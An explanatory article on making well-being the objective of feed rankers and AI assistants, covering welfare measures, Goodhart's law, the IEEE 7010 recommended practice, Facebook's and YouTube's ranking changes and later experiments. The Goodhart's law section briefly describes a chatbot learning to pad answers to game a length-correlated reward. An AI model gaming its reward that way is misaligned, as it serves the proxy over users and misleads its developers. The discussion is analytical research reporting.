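# Well-being as the objective of recommender systems and AI assistants

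## How well-being is measured, and what the IEEE 7010 standard asks for

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Social media feeds, video sites, online shops and news apps all depend on one. Similarly, training an AI assistant, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, makes some answers more likely than others. In both cases, a team picks an objective, the quantity it wants the system to increase. In most products, the objective is made up of things that are easy to record, such as clicks, minutes watched and thumbs-up ratings.

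Researchers, standards bodies and some of the companies that run recommender systems have tried to make people's well-being the objective. Well-being, or welfare, means how well a person's life goes for that person. Making it the objective requires a view of what it consists of, a way to measure it, and a way to use the measurement in the calculation that ranks items.

### How a recommender scores an item

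Large feeds commonly rank by a weighted sum. For each candidate item, statistical models estimate how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking, commenting or watching to the end. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = Σ w(a) × p(a)

Here a runs over the possible actions, p(a) is the predicted probability of an action and w(a) is its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 5. A holiday photo with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. A political post with a 10% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 and ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 2, the photo scores 0.32 and the post 0.26, so the photo ranks first even though neither the user nor the items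 have changed.

This formula uses engagement, meaning what users do with items, for practical reasons. A model can predict an action only if it is trained on many past cases, and a large platform logs billions of clicks and viewing times, each within seconds and tied to one user and one item. Advertising income also tends to rise with the time people spend on the platform. Platforms have no such log of well-being, which changes over months and for many reasons at once, so a company has to ask users about it. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) lists the mismatch between slow changes in well-being and fast optimisation among the obstacles it identifies.

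The calculation doesn't have to use engagement, though. A company can ask a sample of users whether a particular video was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and give those predictions a weight like any others.

### Theories of welfare and the measures closest to them

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, a division familiar from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

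Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. The natural way to measure well-being on this view is to survey people's feelings. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes technical standards, gives an overview of such surveys in *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*. The overview includes the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience, which covers twelve feelings, from "joyful" and "contented" to "afraid" and "angry", and Mappiness, a British phone app that records users' reported happiness along with their location.

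On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The closest measures are people's choices and their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked. This theory gives more support to engagement as a measure than other theories of well-being do, because a click is a choice. But a person's choices can conflict with their stated preferences. Van der Maden and colleagues open their article with a viewer at 3 a.m. who has chosen every episode of a binge and regrets it. A desire theorist has to decide which of the viewer's desires counts, and many would favour the one the viewer still has after reflection.

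According to objective-list theories, goods such as health, knowledge and friendship make a life better even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them. Governments measure several of these without asking anyone how they feel. The Human Development Index, for instance, combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per head.

Cantril's ladder, a widely used survey question, fits none of the three exactly. It asks people to place their life on a rung from 0 to 10, where 10 stands for the highest satisfaction, and the *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by the answers. A hedonist can object that the ladder measures what people think of their lives, which may differ from how their days feel. A defender of objective lists can object that people adapt to deprivation and report a high rung anyway. Desire theorists have the least reason to object, since the answer is roughly a person's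 own judgment of how well their life matches what they want from it.

The choice of measure matters because different measures can give conflicting results. In an example from IEEE, recorded crime falls while residents feel no safer, or less safe. Combining measures also requires someone to decide how much each one counts. The United Kingdom's statistics office publishes its well-being indicators side by side in dashboards. Bhutan's government gives nine domains, including health and culture, equal weight and combines them into a single index, Gross National Happiness. Of the two methods, only Bhutan's produces a number that someone could try to maximise.

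### Goodhart's law

All of these measures are proxies, which stand in for something harder to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people start to use it for control, a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes in full. People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people start optimising for it.

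David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The regressional form arises because a proxy measures the goal with some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. In the extremal form, strong optimisation pushes the system into a range where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Half an hour of videos may go with a pleasant evening, for example, but six hours may not. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal share a cause, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. For instance, if informative answers happen to be long, a chatbot may learn to pad its answers, an example adapted from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In the adversarial form, someone games the proxy, such as a publisher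 who writes posts to provoke comments.

A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the regressional effect. Let G be an item's true contribution to a user's welfare, and let the proxy be M = G + error. Suppose that G has variance 1 and the error variance 4, that both follow a normal curve with mean 0, and that they are independent. The variance of M is then 5, and the best estimate of G for an item with a known score is

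expected G = M × 1 / (1 + 4)

An item that scores 4 therefore has an expected welfare of 4/5 = 0.8, and the other 3.2 points are, on average, error. About one item in 27 scores 4 or more. Of the items that score exactly 4, about 19% are worse for the user than an average item.

A feed picks the highest-scoring items from a large pool, which widens the gap. Among 1,000 candidates, the top-scoring item averages about 7.2 on the proxy and 1.4 on welfare, while the item that is best for the user averages about 3.2 on welfare.

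The proxy in this example is still worth using. Dividing every score by five leaves the order unchanged, and ranking by M does much better than ranking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normal. The result changes when large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse item. Watch time could plausibly contain such errors, for example when videos keep playing after the viewer has fallen asleep. A team cannot tell from the proxy alone which case it is in, so it needs a separate measure of welfare for comparison.

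### IEEE 7010-2020

The best-known attempt to standardise such a separate measure came from IEEE. In 2016 its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems began to issue drafts of a guidance document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and it also proposed fourteen standards on subjects such as privacy, transparency and bias. The project on well-being, P7010, began with an ambitious aim. According to the early description quoted in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020), it would set a baseline for the kinds of data that systems should analyse and include "in their programming and functioning" to increase well-being.

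The title of IEEE 7010 became more modest during drafting. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *P7010/D4, Jan 2020* (2020) lists a "Draft Standard for Well-being Metrics" in October 2019 and a "Draft Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact" of autonomous and intelligent systems in January 2020. IEEE's board approved the text on 5 March 2020, and IEEE published it on 1 May.

IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice", which states what adherents should do, while a "standard" in IEEE's strict sense states how they must comply. The fullest public account is *IEEE 7010* (2020), by Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, who were members of the working group that wrote the recommended practice. They explain that it was given this status because the field still had to develop an understanding of how AI affects well-being. Adherence is voluntary, although they suggest that a company could cite it as evidence of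 good faith and might reduce its legal liability.

The standard defines well-being broadly, as the "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing" of individuals, communities and populations, with their economic needs met and a thriving natural environment. This definition doesn't exactly match any of the three philosophical theories, but it is closest to an objective list. Because it covers more than the user, a recommender that pleases its users but harms a community or the natural environment would do badly.

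The standard divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological or mental well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. One passage in the article by Schiff and colleagues refers to twelve domains but lists only eleven, leaving out satisfaction with life, which a later passage includes. The omission is unfortunate for recommender systems because life satisfaction is the domain closest to an overall judgment of well-being.

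### The assessment applied to a video app

The core of IEEE 7010 is a well-being impact assessment with five activities. A hypothetical short-video app that ranks videos in its feed mainly by watch time can illustrate them.

The company's staff begin by writing down what the system is, what need it meets, who uses it, whom else it affects, which good and bad effects are likely, and how they might handle those effects. Users include unintended ones, such as children below the app's age limit. Other affected people include parents, teachers and those who make the videos. Staff then hold interviews and focus groups with people outside the company. Suppose parents complain about lost sleep, and several users mention friends they met in the comments.

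The company uses this material to build a dashboard of indicators, preferably ones that researchers have already validated. For each indicator, it records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes made to it. The app's dashboard might look like this:

| Domain | Indicator and source | Reason | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Hours slept, from a national health survey | Parents' complaints | Asks about weeknights only |
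| Community | Having someone to count on, from an international poll | Friendships in the comments | None |
| Affect | Scale of Positive and Negative Experience | Regret after long sessions | Asks about the past week |
| Satisfaction with life | Cantril's ladder | Overall check | None |

Data planning and collection come next. The company decides whom to survey, how and how often. It takes a baseline, repeats the survey after people have used the product, and surveys a statistically similar population for comparison. Some of this information is sensitive. Schiff and colleagues mention physiological data and facial expressions among the possible sources and acknowledge a tension between measuring well-being and protecting privacy.

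The fourth activity is to analyse the data and improve the system. Suppose that after six months users sleep fifteen minutes less than at baseline, while the comparison group's sleep is unchanged. More users have someone to count on, and ladder scores have not changed. The company might respond by switching off autoplay at night or lowering the weight on watch time. It then moves to the fifth activity, iteration, in which it repeats the cycle, revises the indicators, and may report the results to the public.

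### From a dashboard to an objective

The company would learn things from this procedure that it could never learn from watch time, but it would not learn whether the app had made its users better off, because the dashboard has four rows and no total. IEEE 7010 does not specify how to weight the rows. Suppose a redesigned feed restores sleep by 0.10 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people differ on a scale) and reduces the community indicator by 0.06 SD. With equal weights, the redesign is an improvement, since 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. If community counts three times as much as sleep, the sum is 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, and the company should drop the redesign.

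There is a good argument for leaving them open, because a single index would be an obvious target and so subject to Goodhart's law. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a later proposal for similar metrics, recommends reading indicators together and in context, because some are ambiguous on their own. For example, more use of support services can mean that conditions have worsened or that access has improved. But leaving them open does not change the objective inside the system. A feed has to be ranked by something, and Facebook, for example, had already put a weighted proxy for well-being into its feed in 2018.

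Even with weights, the dashboard's measures could not go straight into the ranking formula, because they describe people over months and the formula needs a number for each item within a fraction of a second. A loss of fifteen minutes' sleep can't be attributed to a particular video. To reduce that loss through the ranking, engineers would have to find something they can predict for each item, such as the chance that the user is still watching after midnight, and then check that lowering it restores sleep. Van der Maden and colleagues say the standard helps with defining, measuring and optimising for well-being, but they find no direct guidance in it for turning an assessment into a design change.

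Attribution is another weak point, as acknowledged in the standard itself. People who start using a video app in a given month may already be sleeping badly, and a comparison group matched on age and income may not match them on sleep. Schiff and colleagues accept that it is hard to link changes over time to one product, but conclude that organisations should refine the assessment rather than abandon it. Randomly assigning users to different feeds would give a firmer answer, but it would require the large samples that well-being surveys need.

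Companies also largely decide for themselves what to do about a bad result. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) regard guidance on how to respond as the hardest part of such assessments, because there is no one-to-one mapping from impacts to fixes, and they doubt that anyone could write one. They also describe how companies separate the staff who consider social effects from the engineers who build the system. In such a company, one team could keep an excellent dashboard of well-being indicators while another kept tuning the feed for watch time. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* examined 38 such procedures and concluded that they are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. The same conclusion fits IEEE 7010.

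### Use and follow-up since 2020

Schiff and colleagues had no case studies to report in 2020, when the standard was new, and its annexes describe hypothetical organisations. Little use has been documented since then, and most of it is academic. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* illustrates the approach with AI in forest restoration. *IoT-Based Preventive Mental Health Using Knowledge Graphs and Standards for Better Well-Being* (2024) uses the standard's definition of well-being. Van der Maden and colleagues went further by building a design method that draws on the standard and giving it to novice designers. Experts rated the resulting concepts moderately high for feasibility, desirability and the plausibility of their benefits, but these ratings don't measure changes in people's lives.

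There appears to be no published account of a company taking a recommender through all five activities. The standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *IEEE 7010-2020*, lists no use cases. That is weak evidence, since the catalogue depends on users to submit them and companies may assess their products in private. Stronger evidence comes from an IEEE committee on the social implications of technology. *IEEE SSIT Standards Committee Meeting #79 Minutes* (Wishart, 2025) records that members drafting a white paper were still looking for examples of pilots or adoption, particularly of standards that deal with both social and technical matters.

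IEEE has not revised IEEE 7010. The standard's page, IEEE (2020), lists it as active, with no replacement and no current project in its working group. Under IEEE's rules, a standard loses active status after ten years without revision, which for IEEE 7010 would be in 2030. A companion project, P7010.1, was approved in November 2021. It covers the use of IEEE 7010 for corporate environmental, social and governance targets. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)* describes it as pointing to recognised indicators and setting no metrics of its own. As of June 2025, the group had asked for a two-year extension and expected a ballot in 2026. IEEE's 2026 project list, *PARs Under Development*, still shows P7010.1 as unfinished.

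IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* continues the broader effort and is the kind of group that Schiff and colleagues had recommended. It plans implementation guides, recommended indicators, workshops and proposals to extend IEEE 7010, and invites participants to join pilot projects. It describes flourishing as a "measurable standard" for the effects of AI. Its public description lists aims and planned outputs but no results from a deployed system.

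Work outside IEEE has turned to AI assistants. Like IEEE 7010, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is a form of assessment. It groups effects on people into three domains and presents results as "AI Nutrition Labels". *Position* (2026) calls for optimising language models for well-being, a step that IEEE 7010 leaves out. It proposes contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would at first use their answers only to evaluate the model, and would later train on them where validation supports it.

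## Facebook, YouTube and the paper "What are you optimizing for?"

Facebook and YouTube have both changed their ranking with the stated aim of improving something close to well-being. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructed the two cases from company posts, interviews and an investor call. Journalists added much more information about the Facebook case in 2021, when they obtained internal company documents.

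### Facebook: from research to a ranking formula

In December 2017 two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, published a post on whether social media is good or bad for people. They answered that it depends on how people use it. They wrote that messaging friends and commenting on their posts can be beneficial, while passively viewing what others post may make people feel worse. They cited a 2017 review by Verduyn and colleagues, which concluded that passive use provokes envy and social comparison. The review's conclusion about active use was more tentative. When active use predicted well-being, it seemed to do so by making people feel connected.

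That is weak support for changing the ranking. People with close friends probably comment more and are probably happier, so commenting could correlate with well-being without causing it. And even if chatting with friends does improve people's mood, active use also includes quarrelling with strangers, which might not.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal of the company's product teams from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The announcement mentioned well-being several times, but the goal was about interactions. The head of the News Feed then explained that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those posts higher. Within a few weeks, Facebook had turned a finding about how people use social media into a team's target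 and then into a term in the scoring formula.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the internal documents, describes a second motive, which was Facebook's worry that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Users had also been writing fewer original posts for years. The staff who studied the decline "never really figured out why", according to one data scientist, but suspected that professionally made video was crowding out posts from friends. A feed that produced more conversation would address both the well-being research and the decline.

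### One name for two measures

Facebook told investors in 2018 that it measured meaningful social interactions (MSI) with a survey. A panel of thousands of people reported which content they found most meaningful, and the company counted the interactions that people described as meaningful, including those away from Facebook.

According to Hagey and Horwitz, the internal documents describe a points system in which a like earned one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Merrill and Oremus (2021) confirm in the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 the ranking counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes.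 Replies counted for up to 30 likes.

The survey and the points could give very different results, because a user can say on the survey that an exchange meant nothing to them, while the points system scores a long insult as highly as a long message of sympathy. Neither newspaper explains whether Facebook used the survey answers to set the points. Merrill and Oremus give a different rationale for the emoji points: a reaction took slightly more effort than a like and suggested a stronger emotional impression. They also found that Facebook tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt.

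Two invented posts illustrate the effect. Suppose that Facebook's models predict the following responses from every 1,000 people who see a friend's baby photo or a post attacking a town's new parking charges:

| Post | Likes (1 point) | Emoji reactions (5 points) | Long comments (30 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 200 | 20, all "love" | 5 | 200 + 100 + 150 = 450 |
| Parking charges | 40 | 30, all "angry" | 25 | 40 + 150 + 750 = 940 |

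The parking post has a fifth as many likes as the photo but more than twice as many points. The multipliers could rank the photo higher only if an interaction on it counted for at least 2.1 times as much as one on the parking post.

### What happened on Facebook

The company told investors that changes to its video recommendations and other quality changes had cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or about 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg presented such losses as worth accepting in exchange for time that was more valuable to users. But a fall in hours is weak evidence about users' welfare, and the new ranking also benefited Facebook. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day.

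Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. The change had some benefits, since people found posts from close connections more meaningful and those posts were more trustworthy. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from giving extra weight to comments and reshares was greater than these benefits. The company's researchers found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts.

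Publishers and politicians also adapted to the formula. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

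These accounts are evidence of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but they come from sources with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own tone. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused those divisions, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by Facebook's own data scientists that its approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

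Facebook was slow to correct the weight it gave emoji reactions. In 2018 it cut that weight from five likes to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news, but proposals to give anger a lower weight than other emotions failed that year. In 2020 it reduced all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Until then, a user who clicked "angry" to show dislike of a post, as Zuckerberg had once suggested, helped similar posts spread.

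The last cut had the most encouraging results in the Facebook case. Merrill and Oremus report that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. But the baby photo would still have scored lower than the parking post. With "love" at two points, "angry" at zero and comments at 30, the photo scores 390 and the parking post 790. The photo would score higher only if a long comment were worth less than 10 points.

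Facebook's integrity team, which worked on content quality, also proposed changing the weight on comments and reshares. The formula gave a post extra credit if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Facebook reduced this credit for political and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so limited false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a means to well-being, but a material loss of MSI was now a reason to reject a change meant to reduce harm.

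Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, defended the company, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for such sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

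### YouTube: from views to satisfaction

YouTube changed its objective at least twice. In 2011 its engineers were building a system to suggest what to watch next, and the obvious aim was to increase views. Cristos Goodrow, later a vice president of engineering, urged the company's leaders to maximise watch time instead. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Although each counts as one view, the first adds seven times as much watch time.

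Watch time is harder to inflate with a misleading title, because a disappointed viewer leaves. But in saying "by definition", Goodrow assumes that people who watch for longer are better off, which YouTube needed to find out. Stray cites television research by Frey and colleagues, who found that people with incomplete control over their own behaviour watch more than they think is best for them and have lower well-being as a result.

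To pursue the new objective, the company set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, and its engineers looked for changes that would increase watch time by as little as 0.2%. In 2016 they found about 150. If each had added exactly 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%.

From about 2015 YouTube also used item-level surveys, short questions asking users whether they were satisfied with a particular recommendation. Google, YouTube's owner, later said it introduced the surveys because longer viewing did not necessarily mean a positive experience. A 2019 technical paper by Zhao and colleagues describes a YouTube recommender with two groups of objectives, one for engagement, such as clicks, and one for satisfaction.

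YouTube's satisfaction group included likes as well as ratings of recommendations. On Facebook's scale a like was the most basic form of engagement, so the same click can count as satisfaction at YouTube and engagement at Facebook. A rating of one video also leaves out the effect of a whole evening's viewing, since someone may be satisfied with each of ten videos and still regret staying up to watch them.

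YouTube accepted a loss of watch time in at least one case. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose preview image showed a baby in a pot on a stove. The decision had reduced watch time by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months watch time had risen above its earlier level. Goodrow attributed the rise to people seeking out more satisfying videos.

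If that is right, a team that cared only about watch time and relied on a three-week test would have reversed a decision that eventually increased watch time. But the evidence is weak. Goodrow told the story for John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*, a book that advocates managing by numerical targets. Stray, who quotes it, gives no figure for the increase and no comparison group that would rule out other causes.

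### The missing outcomes

Stray's main criticism of both companies is that they published no evaluation of how their changes affected people. Neither disclosed how much meaningful interactions or satisfaction had risen, or whether users felt more connected or more satisfied with their lives. Stray also found no record that either company had consulted the people it meant to benefit. The documents leaked a year later supplied some of the missing evidence, including Facebook's surveys of feed quality and its findings on misinformation, but these describe the feed rather than how users' lives were going.

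Measuring each user's well-being would still miss effects on the community. Stray argues that a community's well-being is more than the sum of its members' satisfaction, because what benefits one person can harm others. For example, every resident of a town might enjoy a feed full of attacks on the other side, and the town might become harder to govern as a result. Averages can also hide losses within a group. If a new ranking raises life satisfaction by 0.05 SD for 90% of users and lowers it by 0.20 SD for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.025 SD.

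### "What are you optimizing for?"

The same year, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell presented a workshop paper that treated the two platforms' changes as part of a wider pattern. A later version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), lists two more authors, whose employer had kept their names off earlier versions. It compares recommenders to other AI systems that should act on the values of the people they serve, and begins with what companies already do.

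"What are you optimizing for?" finds three steps in how designers fix recommender systems. In the first, identification, they notice a bad outcome and name a concept behind it, such as clickbait. In the second, operationalization, they find a way to detect the concept. Early systems used simple signals, such as how quickly people came back after clicking a link. Most large systems now train a model on examples that people have labelled, which works better but can reproduce the labellers' mistakes. For instance, models that detect "toxic" comments can make errors that are biased by race and gender.

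The third step, adjustment, changes how much of the labelled material people see. A company can add the concept to the objective during training, or it can remove or re-rank items when it serves them. It can also track the concept as a headline measure and prefer product changes that improve it. Facebook used MSI as a headline measure as well as in its formula, which is why an expected fall in MSI could block the integrity team's proposal.

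Stray and colleagues object that the procedure is reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and a fix can create a new problem that is harder to measure. Replacing clicks with time spent, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each round of research, labelling and training takes months or years. Because designers choose which problems to work on, the procedure favours their own moral views and the problems that they and their friends notice.

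The Facebook documents support the complaint about delay but suggest a different cause for some of it. By 2019, staff had identified the problem with angry reactions and had a remedy that required changing a number in the formula, not building a new model. This delay came from having to get managers to agree, and better ways of finding problems would not have removed that obstacle.

The first of the paper's four proposals is to develop useful measures of whether a recommender serves people's values, with standard tests for each field. The paper points to IEEE 7010 as a source of well-being indicators. One case it cites did measure well-being outcomes. Researchers at the telecommunications company Telefónica matched a health app's suggestions to users' personalities, for instance by recommending social activities to extroverts, and reported a meaningful improvement in well-being.

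The second proposal is to involve users and other affected people in the design. The example is a food charity that had to decide which recipient should get each donation. Volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as short journeys or the poverty of a neighbourhood. For every donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings to choose one, giving a recipient more points the higher each model ranked it. The researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer. However, the charity's stakeholders are few and share a purpose, while Facebook has billions of users, some of whom want opposite things.

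The third proposal, interactive value learning, would let users teach the system what they value through ongoing exchanges, instead of having it infer this from their clicks. One technique the paper suggests, inverse reward design, treats an objective someone has written down as evidence of what they wanted, not as a complete statement of it. A recommender built this way might treat a request for "more videos about running" as a sign of interest in fitness, and check with the user before filling the feed with races.

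The fourth proposal is to rely on people's informed judgments after the event. A platform could show users a summary of what they had watched over the past month, give them time to think about it, and ask how well it matched their goals. This would detect regret about a whole evening of watching, which ratings of single videos miss. As with the surveys in IEEE 7010, though, engineers would have to work out which videos to show less often.

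### Why user control is not enough

Stray regards giving people direct control over their feeds as essential but not sufficient. Such control seems to avoid most of these difficulties by letting people decide for themselves what is good for them, but they can manage only a few settings, too few to express a subtle idea of a good life. Controls that accept ordinary language might help, but most users will probably leave most settings alone, so the defaults still have to promote well-being. Some people also lack the information or the means to choose the best option.

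Stray's remaining reason is that choices that are good for each person can add up to a bad result for all of them, even if everyone uses the controls perfectly. For example, a user who asks for calmer political news still depends on what parties and publishers write, and they write for everyone else's feeds.

A federal judge approved Meta's 2026 settlement with US state attorneys general over harm to children in August, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit by default, which a parent can lift, but a feed without personalised ranking is only an option, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The announced terms do not specify what the personalised feed should rank for.

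## Experiments that changed what feeds rank for

Facebook and YouTube changed their rankings without publishing how users fared afterwards. Since then, researchers have compared different rankings and published their methods and results. Most of their studies measured what people saw, how they felt about it or what they did next, and only a few measured well-being.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

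Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people the tweets they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

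The chronological set is a good comparison because it depends on whom the user follows. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in both sets, so any extra anger in the engagement set comes from the ranking.

Milli and colleagues found that the engagement-ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the chronological ones and 0.24 SD more hostility towards political opponents. Readers felt 0.27 SD angrier but also 0.12 SD happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general.

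On average, users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for stated preference across the whole feed but a bad one for political tweets.

The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and hostility than Twitter's, and more happiness. But most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. A left-leaning user, for example, would see fewer conservatives attacking liberals but about as many liberals attacking conservatives. Ranking by stated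 preference could therefore show people more content that agrees with them.

One variant largely avoided this drawback. When two tweets had the same score, it ranked the one without hostility towards opponents first, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. However, this variant relies on the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad, as well as on what users want.

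Nobody used the simulated feed. It drew on about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, while Twitter could choose from far more. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Economists often trust choices over survey answers, since people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Even so, the gap between behaviour and stated wishes extends beyond this sample. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values.

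### Surveys and quality signals inside the platforms

The simulated feed had another advantage over a real one because it used people's actual answers. A platform can survey people about only a tiny share of what they see and has to predict the rest of their answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how well this works. It came out of a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, and a journal version followed in 2025.

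Five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys. One reported that its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If predictions and answers both follow a normal curve, choosing posts by such predictions gives about a fifth of the improvement of choosing by the answers themselves. That may still be worthwhile, particularly when a platform has thousands of posts to choose from, but the simulated Twitter feed is close to a best case.

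The wording of the question also affects the answers. Participants said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a standard so easy to meet that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. They had also seen users answer differently when asked whether they liked a post and whether it was good for the world. A company can use such differences to choose a question that suits its goals. According to former employees, Facebook chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

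In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added a new factor to its ranking of political posts, which was a prediction of whether users would say in a survey that a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Platforms also use quality signals, which are scores that don't depend on who is viewing the item, for instance for being clickbait. Facebook once removed some of these signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. This fits YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos. Stray's account of the YouTube case gives no comparison group, but Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time later rose relative to users who had not had the change.

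Most workshop participants believed that quality signals improve retention, meaning that people keep coming back. Several platforms also reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. But Cunningham and colleagues write that they "do not know of any clear public evidence" on whether ranking by surveys improves retention. Outsiders have to rely on what unnamed platforms told the workshop, and much of the public evidence on related questions comes from leaked Facebook documents. The platforms that attended may also be unusually interested in surveys. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys as ranking signals as "far from pervasive".

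If surveys improve retention, companies have a commercial reason to use them. Higher retention would not show that users are better off, since people also return to products out of habit.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, went further by altering real feeds for months and asking participants about their well-being. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers' server then reordered, removed or added posts before the feed appeared. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged and with the same delay.

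The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a US presidential election, and the final sample was 9,386 people. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The fifth, Add News, was designed to increase knowledge of the news. None was mainly an attempt to raise individual well-being.

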